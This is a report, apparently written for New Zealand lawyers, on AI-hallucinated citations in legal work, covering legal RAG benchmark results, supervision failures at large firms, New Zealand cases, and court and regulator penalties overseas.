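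In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by pairing four language models with two search methods. They asked 149 questions in English about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil law. They split each answer into separate factual claims and compared the claims with the evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

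| Language model | GDPR, search by words | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil law, search by words | Civil law, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

The search method mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-5 made errors far more often with search by meaning, while GPT-4 did better with it. A firm therefore learns little about a product's accuracy from knowing which model it uses, and the error rate could change after an update to the product's search.

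Most of the answers with errors contained only one wrong claim. With its better search method, GPT-5 averaged 18 claims per GDPR answer. Only 1.5 per cent of those claims were wrong, but a fifth of the answers contained an error. A reviewer who spot-checks three or four claims in such an answer will usually miss the wrong one.

The researchers also wrote 142 new questions with legal experts. The systems did badly on those with a false premise, such as a question asking which rule allows something that no rule allows. Litigators often ask such questions because they start with the result the client wants and look for authority to support it.

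The figures come from tests of research prototypes using models that are now at least a generation old, and the questions were about legislation, not case law. The paper also reports a stricter measure that counts only contradicted claims. For some systems, this measure is higher than the broader one that should include it, so the broader figures are safer to use.

Articles about legal AI still quote old accuracy figures. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reported false answers to at least one query in six. The full study, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent. The researchers tested those products in 2024, and both companies have since released new ones. Vendors' own results are not a substitute for independent tests. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*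 (Alexander, 2026) describes lawyers reviewing CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel and designed the benchmark.

A New Zealand firm can get better evidence by testing the tool itself. It could take 50 research questions from closed files, where its lawyers already know the answer, and include some traps, such as a question with a false premise, a decision that the Supreme Court later reversed, or a case like *Dorchester* that sounds relevant but isn't. Fifty questions are enough to expose a bad tool, but even if the tool made no mistakes, the firm could be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate on such questions was below about 6 per cent.

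### How checking failed at Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026 the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. A week later it learned from another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, that the motion contained errors. In its letter of apology to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

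The firm already had most of the controls that a consultant would recommend. Lawyers could not use generative AI until they had finished two training modules, and the firm tracked completion. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently. A separate citation review, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI, was supposed to catch any remaining errors.

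The drafters did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed both the AI errors and other errors that seem to have been human. The letter does not explain why the review missed them.

MinterEllisonRuddWatts puts the number of inaccuracies at more than 40, and many of those in the list of corrections attached to the letter were ordinary mistakes. The motion cited a real case, *Soundview Elite*, with the wrong volume, page and year, much as Mr Jones had done with *Teddy*. The firm also had to replace the words it had quoted from another real case, *Team Systems*. Comparing the motion with the judgments would have exposed both errors. The training records could show that a lawyer had taken the course, but not whether anyone had checked the motion against the judgments.

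### How supervision failed at Pinsent Masons

The case of Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, is better documented because the court saw the chat logs. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, an insolvency application, Judge Mullen (2026) asked the firm what power the court had to release a departing liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced a version of rule 12.37(5) that gave the court this power, but the real rule is about who may apply.

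The junior emailed the invented text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none, but she assumed the junior had found one. On 30 March the junior had the program draft a letter to the court.

| Time | Event on 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.10pm | The partner replies that the documents look "good to go", without checking the rule |
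| 2.10pm | The senior associate approves the letter after a cursory look, because the partner has already seen it |
| 2.27pm | The junior asks the program for the exact wording of the rule and gets the invented text again, with a strong recommendation to verify it |
| 2.42pm | After more questions, the program again recommends checking the government's legislation website |
| 2.51pm | The junior removes the quotation marks and sends the letter |

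At Pinsent Masons, two supervisors had approved the letter, but neither had looked up the rule. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred when they check independently, but close to one in ten when the second relies on the first. The clearest warnings came after both approvals, and the junior passed none of them on.

The judge looked up rule 12.37(5), found that it contained nothing of the kind and asked for an explanation. The senior associate assumed the text was the junior's own summary of several rules and told the junior to explain it that way. The junior pasted her messages into the program, which turned them into a second letter. The judge called that letter a rationale constructed after the event. He wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure it covered its clients'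 costs.

The firm's AI policy had warned about hallucinations and required users to fact-check all output. It also required an appropriately qualified person to check client work. Yet the senior associate told the court she had not known about hallucinations at the time.

The logs also show the value of retrieval. When the program first supplied the rule's wording, it labelled the answer as based on "general legal knowledge". More than three weeks later, the junior pasted in the full text of the real rule 12.37, and the program immediately answered that the quoted words did not appear in it. A lawyer could have made the same comparison in a few minutes before sending the first letter.

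### The choices a firm has to make

Permission to use the tool should depend on the task. Mistakes are fairly easy to spot in a summary of a contract that the lawyer has open on the next screen. Research for a court document is riskier, so a firm can require lawyers to select a New Zealand source for that work and forbid them to rely on any answer that does not link to one. That rule would have stopped the Pinsent Masons letter at the first draft.

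One named person, preferably not the drafter, should open every authority in the final document and follow the checking steps described earlier. A drafter who already believes the argument will tend to read the case generously. The partner who signs can then look at the marked paragraph of each judgment instead of asking the drafter whether everything is fine. If anyone changes a passage after approval, even its punctuation, the checker should check it again. At Pinsent Masons, the missing quotation marks were a sign that something was wrong, but neither supervisor knew that the junior had removed them.

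A short table in the client's file is enough to record these checks. The firm should also keep the AI logs. The 2023 Guidelines advise lawyers to turn off chat history where they can, but that advice was mainly about public chatbots. In a secure system, the history belongs in the client's file. Pinsent Masons could tell the court what had happened only because its program had kept 59 pages of transcripts.

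Judge Mullen said juniors' supervisors should have made clear that juniors must check every reference an AI tool gives them, and must report whether they used AI and whether they checked the result. Juniors will be candid only if the firm treats AI use as normal, because someone who expects a reprimand for using the tool has a good reason to keep quiet about it. Supervisors need the same training, or they won't recognise what they are reviewing.

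AI also creates a longer-term problem for training junior lawyers. Maasland, a partner at MinterEllisonRuddWatts, notes in *AI and the legal profession* that juniors have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now handles. A lawyer who has read few judgments will find it harder to notice when a summary misses the point of one. Maasland suggests structured supervision, secondments and earlier contact with clients. Checking citations could also help, since it makes juniors read cases.

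How well client data is protected depends mostly on the contract with the vendor. A firm should find out whether the vendor trains models on its documents, how long it keeps them, who can see them and in which country it stores them. Harvey lists its Wolters Kluwer source as available in its American, European and Australian regions, so a New Zealand client's documents may well be stored overseas. The firm should also limit access internally, so that a team acting for one company cannot search a competitor's files. Letting lawyers use public chatbots instead is worse. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts, a British tribunal has warned that uploading confidential material to a public tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege.

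Small firms can get source-linked answers without buying Harvey. The New Zealand Law Society's *AI research tools and training* describes a Wolters Kluwer assistant that draws on the publisher's own content and is available through the Law Society Library. However, lawyers have to use a library computer or the library's wireless network, according to the Law Society's *Case Law (New Zealand)*.

### Did the Supreme Court make the purchase look prescient?

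LawFuel's headline has some merit. A tool tied to New Zealand judgments would probably have prevented five of the six false citations the Supreme Court listed in *Jones* and *Chen*, all except *Dorchester*. Lawyers with an approved tool also have less reason to try a public chatbot. A firm that bought one in July 2025 had time to start training people to use it before the Court issued its warning.

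But the Court directed the warnings at self-represented litigants, as Buddle Findlay points out, although the risks for lawyers are just as clear. The danger of false citations was also well known by the time Bell Gully signed. The judiciary had told lawyers in December 2023 that chatbots invent cases, and the English High Court had decided *Ayinde* nearly seven weeks before the announcement.

Buying Harvey also did not guarantee that the firm's citations would be right. Harvey's Wolters Kluwer source for New Zealand law would not be available for almost nine months, and Bell Gully presented the platform as a way to handle large projects and complex work, without mentioning false citations. A lawyer who uses Harvey has the same duty to check citations as Mr Jones had.

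A rule about checking the tool's output would be better evidence of foresight than buying the tool. Wynn Williams published such a rule with its announcement. Bell Gully may already have had one, but its announcement does not mention one.

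## What happens in New Zealand when a false citation is found

Most people caught citing an invented case in New Zealand have received only a reminder to check their sources. The known exception is *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile Ltd*, in which the Employment Relations Authority increased a costs award partly because a litigant kept citing nonexistent cases after a warning. News searches in December 2026 found no New Zealand lawyer disciplined for a false citation. Anyone who discovers one in their own document should correct it before the other side notices.

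### What the filer should do

New Zealand has no set procedure for withdrawing a false citation. The 2023 Guidelines explain what to do after typing suppressed information into a chatbot, but not what to do after filing a case that does not exist. These steps follow from the duty not to mislead the court and from how judges have reacted so far:

1. Email the court registry and every other party as soon as the mistake comes to light. Finding a replacement case can wait.
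2. Identify each false citation by paragraph and say what is wrong with it: the case does not exist, the reference is wrong, or the case does not support the point.
3. Withdraw the passage, or file a corrected version with the changes marked. If the invented case was the only support for an argument, say whether the argument still stands. A mistake in a sworn affidavit needs a second affidavit to correct it.
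4. Explain how the mistake happened, and name the AI tool if there was one.
5. Recheck every other citation from the same source, including those in earlier documents, and report the result.
6. Offer to pay for the time the other side has lost, if that is affordable.

The message can be as short as this: "Paragraph 12 of my submissions of 3 March cites a High Court case called *Smith v Brown*. I have searched for it and believe it does not exist. It came from a chatbot and I did not check it. I withdraw paragraph 12. I have now read the other five cases I cited, and they support the points I made."

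The explanation has to be true, even if it is embarrassing. Pinsent Masons' second letter to the English court harmed the firm more than a plain apology would have. Pointing to the chatbot's confirmation of the case doesn't help either. In *Kipping v Electrical Workers Registration Board* (2025), a self-represented litigant supported his argument about isolator switches with an AI tool's answer. Thomson Reuters' *New Zealand Court of Appeal evaluates AI-generated content of submission* reports that the court said this took him "no further".

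A lawyer should also disclose the false citation to the firm's insurer and to the client, who may have paid for the research. Holden advises lawyers to keep the AI drafts with the final submissions so that they can show how they reviewed them. Self-represented litigants would also do well to save their chats, because a chat in which the litigant asks for real cases and gets invented ones is good evidence of an honest mistake.

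### What the other side should do

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law expert at the University of Auckland, told Newstalk ZB that the opposing side will typically review the citations and tell the court if a case does not exist.

The opponent should search for the case name and the number separately and write down what each search finds. Judge King (2025), in *LMN v STC*, dealt with a citation to "Fowlie v Stonex (No 2) [2015] NZEmpC 94". Borthwick (2026), in *Can AI replace your lawyer?*, looked up the number and found that it belongs to a dispute between a meat workers' union and the company AFFCO. Finding a different case under the number is much better evidence of a false citation than a failed name search, because it rules out a gap in the database.

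The next step is to ask the filer for a copy of the judgment within a set time, perhaps two working days. This lets someone who has made a typing error fix it without involving the judge. If the hearing is tomorrow, or no copy arrives, the opponent should file a one-page memorandum that lists the citations, describes the searches and states the order the opponent wants. The opponent does not need to allege that the filer used AI, which may be hard to prove, because a case that does not exist is no use to the court whoever invented it.

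An opponent who wants costs should record the time spent on the false citations separately from the rest of the case. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spends three hours on the searches, the letter and the memorandum, the false citations have cost the client $1,200. The client may not recover all of it, but without a separate record the judge would have to guess how much time they took.

### What the judge can do

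The judge's simplest response is to ignore the false citation and decide the point without it. The judge can also order copies of every case cited and ask whether the filer used AI. The 2023 Guidelines require the filer to answer that question.

If a false citation has wasted time, the judge can take that into account when awarding costs, and a representative may have to pay personally. RNZ's *Rare Employment Court ruling against employment advocate* (2025) describes a rare order of this kind against an advocate who was not a lawyer. That case was about the advocate's "entirely unacceptable" conduct and had no reported connection with AI, but it shows that an advocate who files invented cases cannot assume that the client will bear the cost.

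A judge can also refer a lawyer to the Law Society. In a serious case, the contempt power and the criminal law described earlier can also apply.

### The cases so far

| Case | Who relied on the false cases | What was false | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wikeley v Kea Investments* [2024] NZCA 609 | Self-represented appellant | Cases in a memorandum | The other side's lawyer | Memorandum withdrawn; Guidelines noted |
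| *LMN v STC (No 2)* [2025] NZEmpC 46 | Self-represented plaintiff | One invented case | Probably the judge | Reminder; her application still succeeded |
| *Cunningham v HealthAlliance* (2025), Employment Court | Mr Cunningham | Cases cited on two procedural points | Not reported | The court found that the cases did not exist; no penalty reported |
| *QTR v BXD* [2025] NZERA 716 | Employee in a disciplinary process | Nonexistent or wrongly cited cases | Not reported | Reminder; separate order about confidential information |
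| *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile* [2026] NZERA 106 | Self-represented applicant | Cases that did not exist or that nobody could find | Not reported | Increased costs |
| *RAP Holdings v Vero Insurance* [2026] NZHC 1819 | Company director | One apparently invented case | Vero's lawyer | Director refused permission to represent the company, mainly for other reasons |

In *Wikeley*, the litigant had a McKenzie friend and did not at first disclose that he had used AI. He withdrew a memorandum dated 10 September 2024, and the Court of Appeal took note of another dated 12 September, according to Thomson Reuters' *Use of GenAI noted by Court of Appeal*.

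In *LMN*, a litigant cited an invented case and still won her application. The Employment Court had ordered her to pay $12,000 as security for costs, which is money the court holds in case the plaintiff loses and has to pay the other side. She asked to pay by instalments and cited *Fowlie* to show that the court takes a party's finances into account. Judge King told her that no such case existed and reminded her to check AI output. The judge still gave her until 12 June 2025 to pay, in seven instalments, because this was consistent with the court's "equity and good conscience" jurisdiction.

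The plaintiff had to pay $500 in costs because she had missed the original deadline and made an unnecessary application for permission to file more submissions, not because of *Fowlie*. King kept the award small because the defendant, a small rural school, had filed only one page in response. The school had made no submissions, so the judge or someone on the court's staff probably discovered the invented case.

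The cases Mr Cunningham cited were also easy to disprove. Borthwick looked up the two case numbers and found a costs judgment in favour of the Horowhenua District Council and a settlement with the tax department. She writes that New Zealand decision-makers have usually rejected arguments that rest on invented cases and referred litigants to the Guidelines.

In a later costs judgment in 2026, the Employment Court awarded Mr Cunningham $2,500 and his opponent, healthAlliance, $8,427, plus a $337 filing fee each, so he owed a net $5,927. According to Sprintlaw's *healthAlliance NZ Ltd v Cunningham*, the awards concerned healthAlliance's delay in complying with a court order and Mr Cunningham's failure to pay earlier costs. The account does not mention false citations, so the awards do not appear to be a penalty for them. The court gave healthAlliance less than it had asked for, partly because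 both sides had dragged out the case. A judge could use the same reasoning against a party who wastes time with invented cases.

*QTR* is a borderline example because the false cases were in a document the employee had prepared for the employer's disciplinary investigation (Prisk, 2026, *Employee Breaches Confidentiality by Using GenAI*). The employee had also uploaded confidential information to AI tools, and the employer later asked the Employment Relations Authority to stop the employee from uploading any more company information. The Authority issued a compliance order, but the invented cases led only to a reminder. Duncan Cotterill's *AI use in Disciplinary Processes* notes that the employer could seek a penalty if the employee disobeyed the order.

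There are almost certainly more cases than these. Leary, in *Employment Court notes apparent use of GenAI*, says *LMN* is apparently the third New Zealand decision to mention a party's use of AI, after *Wikeley* and the immigration case *DK (Skilled Migrant)*. When Borthwick consulted Damien Charlotin's international database for her January 2026 article, it listed only *Wikeley*, *LMN* and *Cunningham* for New Zealand, although *QTR* had been decided by then. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. If a litigant quietly withdraws a false citation and the judge never mentions it, the incident will not appear in his database or in any other list of judgments.

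### How much did the false cases cost in *O'Driscoll*?

The public commentary does not establish what happens in New Zealand when a false citation is found. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that the Employment Relations Authority awarded increased costs "in part" because the applicant had relied on cases that did not exist or that nobody could find. The applicant's final submissions still cited nonexistent cases, even after the Guidelines had come up in the proceeding. The firm does not give the size of the award or the increase, or the other reasons for the increase, so it is unclear how much the false cases added.

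Suppose, as an invented example, that the Authority raised a standard award of $4,500 to $6,000. If the respondent's lawyer had spent two hours at $300 an hour looking for cases that did not exist, $600 of the $1,500 increase, or 40 per cent, would cover that time. The rest might reflect other conduct, such as late documents or hopeless arguments. An Authority member may also choose a round figure to mark disapproval, and the increase could not then be divided this way.

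The Authority does not increase costs every time a party runs a weak case, so the applicant in *O'Driscoll* must have done something worse for it to grant an increase of any size. HCAMag's *'Partial success is still success'* describes a 2026 decision in which an employer had to pay $8,600 in costs. The employer had asked for an extra $5,000 for time spent on the worker's failed claims, and the worker had asked for an extra $900 because the employer's counterclaims had failed. The Authority refused both requests, and a further $500 for each side's submissions on costs, on the principle that awards should remain modest.

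### Losing the right to speak for a company

In *RAP Holdings*, a company with one director and shareholder sued the insurer Vero over earthquake damage to a house in Christchurch. A company normally needs a lawyer in the High Court, so the director asked permission to represent it himself. Vero's lawyer pointed out that his application cited a case that seemed to be an AI hallucination. The director did not dispute that he had used AI, and he apologised.

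The High Court refused to let the director represent his company. According to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court prevents director who used AI to draft filing from representing his company*, his reliance on AI was one reason the court doubted that he could deal with the complex legal issues. The court was also unsure what the claim was. The company had bought the house in 2016 and later taken over the sellers' remaining insurance rights, but after Vero argued that the sellers had no rights left to transfer, the director removed the transfer from his amended claim. The court also doubted his objectivity because he lived in the house.

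On those facts, he would probably have lost the application even if every citation had been correct. The false case still hurt him because it bore directly on whether he could handle a difficult legal argument, which was the question before the court. The refusal was not a punishment, but it could cost the company far more than the $500 award in *LMN*, since the company must now pay a lawyer if it wants to continue.

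### When AI helped

In *Ale v Easthope*, a dispute over possession of a property, a self-represented defendant used ChatGPT to help write her submissions and said so at the start. Associate Judge Gellert called them "well structured and easier to comprehend" than those a litigant without a lawyer might otherwise have produced. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts, the judge also said the disclosure had allowed her to assess the submissions accordingly.

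The case is good evidence that New Zealand judges do not object to AI itself, but weaker evidence that disclosing its use helps a party. The firm concludes that openness about AI supports a party's credibility. This is plausible, but nothing in the firm's account suggests that the defendant had cited an invented case. A judge who learns that AI wrote a document may read it more carefully and find more mistakes. Disclosure is therefore no substitute for checking, but it carries little risk for a litigant who has also checked the document.

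Long submissions can also undo the benefit of using AI. Duncan Cotterill's *Generative AI and employment law* describes a tenant who submitted a 101-page report and 215 pages of evidence to the Tenancy Tribunal, and won $80 after two hearings. The tribunal has since sought to draft more AI guidelines because of concerns about very long submissions.

### From a reminder to a penalty

The best explanation for the increased costs in *O'Driscoll* is that the applicant kept citing nonexistent cases after a warning that referred them to the Guidelines. By contrast, the litigant in *Wikeley* withdrew his document, and the plaintiff in *LMN* had cited one invented case with no reported warning beforehand.

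The number of false citations does not explain the difference, because the Supreme Court imposed no costs sanction on Mr Jones, who had cited several, or on Ms Chen, who had cited many. It is also unlikely that tribunals had simply become stricter by 2026, because *O'Driscoll* probably came before the Supreme Court mentioned costs sanctions in *Chen*. *O'Driscoll* is the Employment Relations Authority's decision number 106 of 2026. The Authority issued at least 746 decisions in 2025, so number 106 probably dates from the first few months of the year.

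However, the evidence is thin, because it rests on one increased award and any other reasons for the increase are unknown. The Authority had also issued an earlier decision in the same dispute, [2025] NZERA 746, which Duncan Cotterill cites as a reminder to parties to check their information. The commentary does not make clear whether the final submissions came before or after that decision. If they came after it, the applicant had ignored a formal written warning, which is much worse than ignoring a remark from the other side.

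The effect of an apology is even less certain. An apology may have helped in *Wikeley*, where the litigant withdrew the memorandum, but the director in *RAP Holdings* apologised and still lost his application. Prompt correction is still worth doing because it limits the other side's wasted time, and so the amount they can reasonably claim.

Decision-makers may become less patient as their workload grows. The Employment Relations Authority received 12 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to Duncan Cotterill, which links the steady rise in claims partly to AI. If an Authority member has to search for cases that do not exist, other people wait longer for a decision.

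### Has any New Zealand lawyer been disciplined?

Two news searches in December 2026 found no report of a New Zealand lawyer being disciplined for filing a false citation, or of a court finding that a New Zealand lawyer had filed one. The New Zealand Law Society's library keeps a list of AI cases involving lawyers' duties and says it will add New Zealand decisions as they become available. In September 2026 the list had headings only for the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the United States.

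Those searches did not cover judgment databases or disciplinary tribunal decisions, so they could have missed a case that no journalist reported. The Law Society's standards committees, which investigate complaints against lawyers, also do much of their work in private, so they may have reprimanded a lawyer without the public knowing.

The searches also found no contempt proceeding over a false citation. This is weaker evidence, because none of the searches was specifically for contempt. But a contempt case over AI would probably attract a lot of attention after *Jones*, so the press is unlikely to have missed one.

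*VA v JL* could mislead someone searching for decisions on AI and complaints about lawyers, because it concerned the reliability of evidence rather than an invented case. The Legal Complaints Review Officer, who reviews standards committees' decisions, considered a chat log translated by ChatGPT. MinterEllisonRuddWatts explains that the officer accepted the translation as the more complete version of the messages.

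## Penalties imposed by courts and regulators overseas

Courts and regulators overseas have imposed much harsher penalties than the reminders and modest costs orders that New Zealand litigants have received. In 2026 an English tribunal struck off a lawyer, an Ontario tribunal suspended another for six months, and the New Mexico Supreme Court held a third in contempt. All three had done something worse than failing once to check a citation. People representing themselves have mostly received warnings, though a few have had to pay.

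| Outcome | Where and when | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | New York federal court, 2024 | A self-represented litigant cited three invented cases |
| Personal costs order | Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, 2026 | A migration lawyer cited 11 invented authorities in two sets of submissions |
| Fine | Delaware federal court, 2026 | Two lawyers shared responsibility for a brief with invented authorities |
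| Referral to a regulator | Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026 | A solicitor never explained seven invented cases and 12 false quotations |
| Limits on practice | Victorian Legal Services Board, 2025 | A solicitor gave a judge an unchecked list of authorities from legal software |
| Two-year ban from one court | European Court of Human Rights, 2026 | A lawyer filed AI-drafted observations with many serious errors |
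| Six-month suspension | Law Society Tribunal, Ontario, 2026 | A lawyer cited three invented cases, then lied about how she had prepared the document |
| Contempt and a $5,000 payment | New Mexico Supreme Court, 2026 | A lawyer filed invented witness testimony in a murder appeal |
| Striking off | Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, England, 2026 | A lawyer cited false authorities, then did it again while explaining the first set |

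### Warnings, costs and fines

In the first well-known case, *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers for a ChatGPT-drafted brief that relied on invented cases. The profession "took note, and largely moved on", according to Legal Futures' *AI will hallucinate*.

A warning is still a common response to a first mistake. In *Dukuray v Experian*, which is listed in Charlotin's database, the judge told the plaintiff that any further invented citations would lead to penalties, possibly including dismissal of the case. The judge took into account that the plaintiff had no lawyer and probably did not know the risks of AI.

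Lawyers are more likely to have to pay. In *Dey v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)*, Gurdial Singh Ranji Singh, an Australian migration lawyer, cited six invented authorities in his client's case. When the Minister sought costs against him personally, he opposed the request in submissions that cited five more. He asked the court to limit his share to A$1,500, according to *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case* (Carolino, 2026). The court ordered him to pay A$9,600 and his client to pay A$6,700, and publicly reprimanded him by naming him.

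The judge accepted that the lawyer was genuinely remorseful and thought he was unlikely to do it again. But the lawyer had admitted the false citations only after the court asked about them. *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI* (Neilson, 2026) reports that he also missed two hearings on costs, so the A$9,600 penalty was not only for the false citations.

Costs orders can be much larger. Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended Ontario lawyer who represented himself, used AI to prepare motions challenging his suspension and had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150. The monitoring group Courtready, quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), described this as the largest such order in Canada. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.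 The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Costs compensate the other side, so unlike a fine, they depend largely on how much work the false citations caused. Legal Futures describes a 2025 California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fake citations but refused to award the other side its costs.

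Candour can affect whether a court fines a lawyer. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

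### Referral to a regulator

A judge who refers a lawyer to a regulator leaves others to decide whether to punish the lawyer. An apology is therefore less likely to prevent a referral than to reduce a fine.

In *Oberoi v Douglas*, Justice Kristen Walker of the Supreme Court of Victoria had her staff check a solicitor's documents and concluded that seven of the cases cited in them did not exist. Her chambers emailed the solicitor, got no answer, and wrote again with a copy to the firm's managing partner. The solicitor promised a full reply but never sent one. Because she had no explanation, the judge thought a disciplinary referral was the practicable course, according to Neilson (2026) in *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI*.

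Mahmood Hussain, an English solicitor, took nearly all the steps that the *Oberoi* solicitor had not. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), a dispute over the return of goods, his firm filed appeal documents with wrong citations and irrelevant cases. One document still contained "your client was a litigant in person", which looks like a chatbot's advice to a lawyer. After the other side's barrister raised the problem, Mr Hussain instructed a barrister to write a new argument, which acknowledged the inaccurate citations. He later apologised without reservation, took a course on generative AI and came to court to answer questions.

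Judge Grimshaw accepted that Mr Hussain was "genuinely remorseful". The judge had also raised the possibility of contempt and told the solicitors that they had a right not to incriminate themselves. *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (Solicitor News, 2026) reports that he referred Mr Hussain, the firm's director and the firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The firm's correction had replaced the main argument but left two of the faulty documents in the new bundle of papers for the hearing.

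The SRA had received 42 reports of AI misuse and fake citations by the time it issued a formal warning in August 2026, according to City AM's *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence*.

### Losing the right to practise

A referral to a regulator can lead to restrictions on a lawyer's practice, as happened after *In re Dayal*. In August 2024 an Australian solicitor admitted that he had given a judge a list of authorities and summaries produced by LEAP, his firm's practice software, without checking them. The judge accepted his apology and said that the referral to the Victorian regulator was not a punishment. But in September 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board required him to work under supervision for two years and barred him from acting as a principal, which means he can no longer run his own practice. Mr Hussain told Judge Grimshaw that his paralegal had also used LEAP's research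 tools, but using a product made for lawyers did not excuse either man.

A court can also exclude a lawyer from its own cases. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants before it. She had cited nonexistent cases, unrelated cases and cases that contradicted her side's argument. She called these "citation errors", but the judges found a pattern of substantive errors, many of which a quick search of the court's database would have revealed (So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

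Lying about the use of AI can do more damage than the false citations. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer with no disciplinary record in 30 years, filed a written argument in May 2025 that linked to four cases. Three did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what she said. When Justice Frederick Myers asked whether she had used ChatGPT, she said no. She then blamed a student, although she had not employed one since the previous summer. In *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, Thiele (2026) writes that she deceived the court three times in two weeks.

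The judge, who did not yet know her explanation was false, accepted her apology and did not pursue contempt. Ms Lee confessed to him only in September, after the Law Society of Ontario had started to investigate. In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay C$10,000. The tribunal called her reliance on invented cases reckless but said it was "extremely troubled" by her lies, according to Law Times' *‘Out of character’*. It noted in her favour that she had almost no experience of ChatGPT, had admitted the misconduct, and had continued to act for a client with little money after legal aid stopped paying.

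Both sides had proposed the six months, so the figure was never contested at a hearing. Treating it as the standard penalty for false citations would be risky, because Ms Lee might well have kept her licence if she had told the truth. Her case also bears on whether New Zealand should require a declaration that citations are real, because she cited false authorities even though Ontario already required lawyers to certify that every authority they cited was authentic.

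The Ohio lawyer Arleesha Wilson was even more evasive. When a federal court asked for copies of four cases it could not find, she filed 1,395 pages that did not include them. At the contempt hearing she offered three different cases before admitting that she had used AI. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500, and the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) shows that the suspension covered five client matters, including one that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it is unclear what penalty the four invented cases would have brought on their own.

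The harshest penalty came from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal in *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Kumar* (2026). Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to practise in England, faced disciplinary charges because he had knowingly employed someone with no right to work. He represented himself and filed a defence with false citations. On 9 April he emailed the SRA to admit that he had used AI to prepare the defence. He had also used AI to draft the email, which contained more false citations.

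The tribunal gave "very substantial weight" to the repetition. The SRA did not allege dishonesty, and the tribunal did not treat typing errors in citations as misconduct. The tribunal rejected Mr Kumar's argument that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. The SRA's own barrister had suggested that acting for himself and not a client counted in Mr Kumar's favour, but the tribunal disagreed because he stood to gain from the false citations.

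Law Gazette reports that the tribunal would have struck him off for either the conviction or the false citations alone. The decision is a serious warning to lawyers, but the tribunal did not have to decide whether false citations would justify striking off a lawyer with an otherwise clean record. New Zealand's Lawyers and Conveyancers Disciplinary Tribunal can also suspend lawyers or strike them off, so a similar case could end the same way there.

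### Contempt in New Mexico and Ontario

*State v Sandoval* is the clearest example of what the New Zealand Supreme Court warned about, although its worst fabrications involved witnesses. Stephen Aarons, who was handling Oscar Renee Sandoval's appeal against a murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The brief he filed included testimony from four people who did not exist and false testimony from three other witnesses. It also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions.

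Aarons admitted that he had not checked the brief. He had not told his client about the errors, or about the court's order to explain them. On 9 September 2026 all five justices held him in direct contempt, which is contempt committed before the court itself. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists the other orders. The justices:

- told him to pay $5,000 into a fund for the protection of clients
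- referred him to the state's disciplinary board
- barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary case ends
- gave the appeal to the public defender's office
- struck out every brief in the appeal, so that the arguments start again.

Aarons called it "an honest mistake". If so, he would have a good defence under *Ayinde*, where the English judges held that negligence is not contempt. Neither account of the New Mexico order mentions a finding that he knew the testimony was false, so the justices seem to have set a lower threshold than the English court did.

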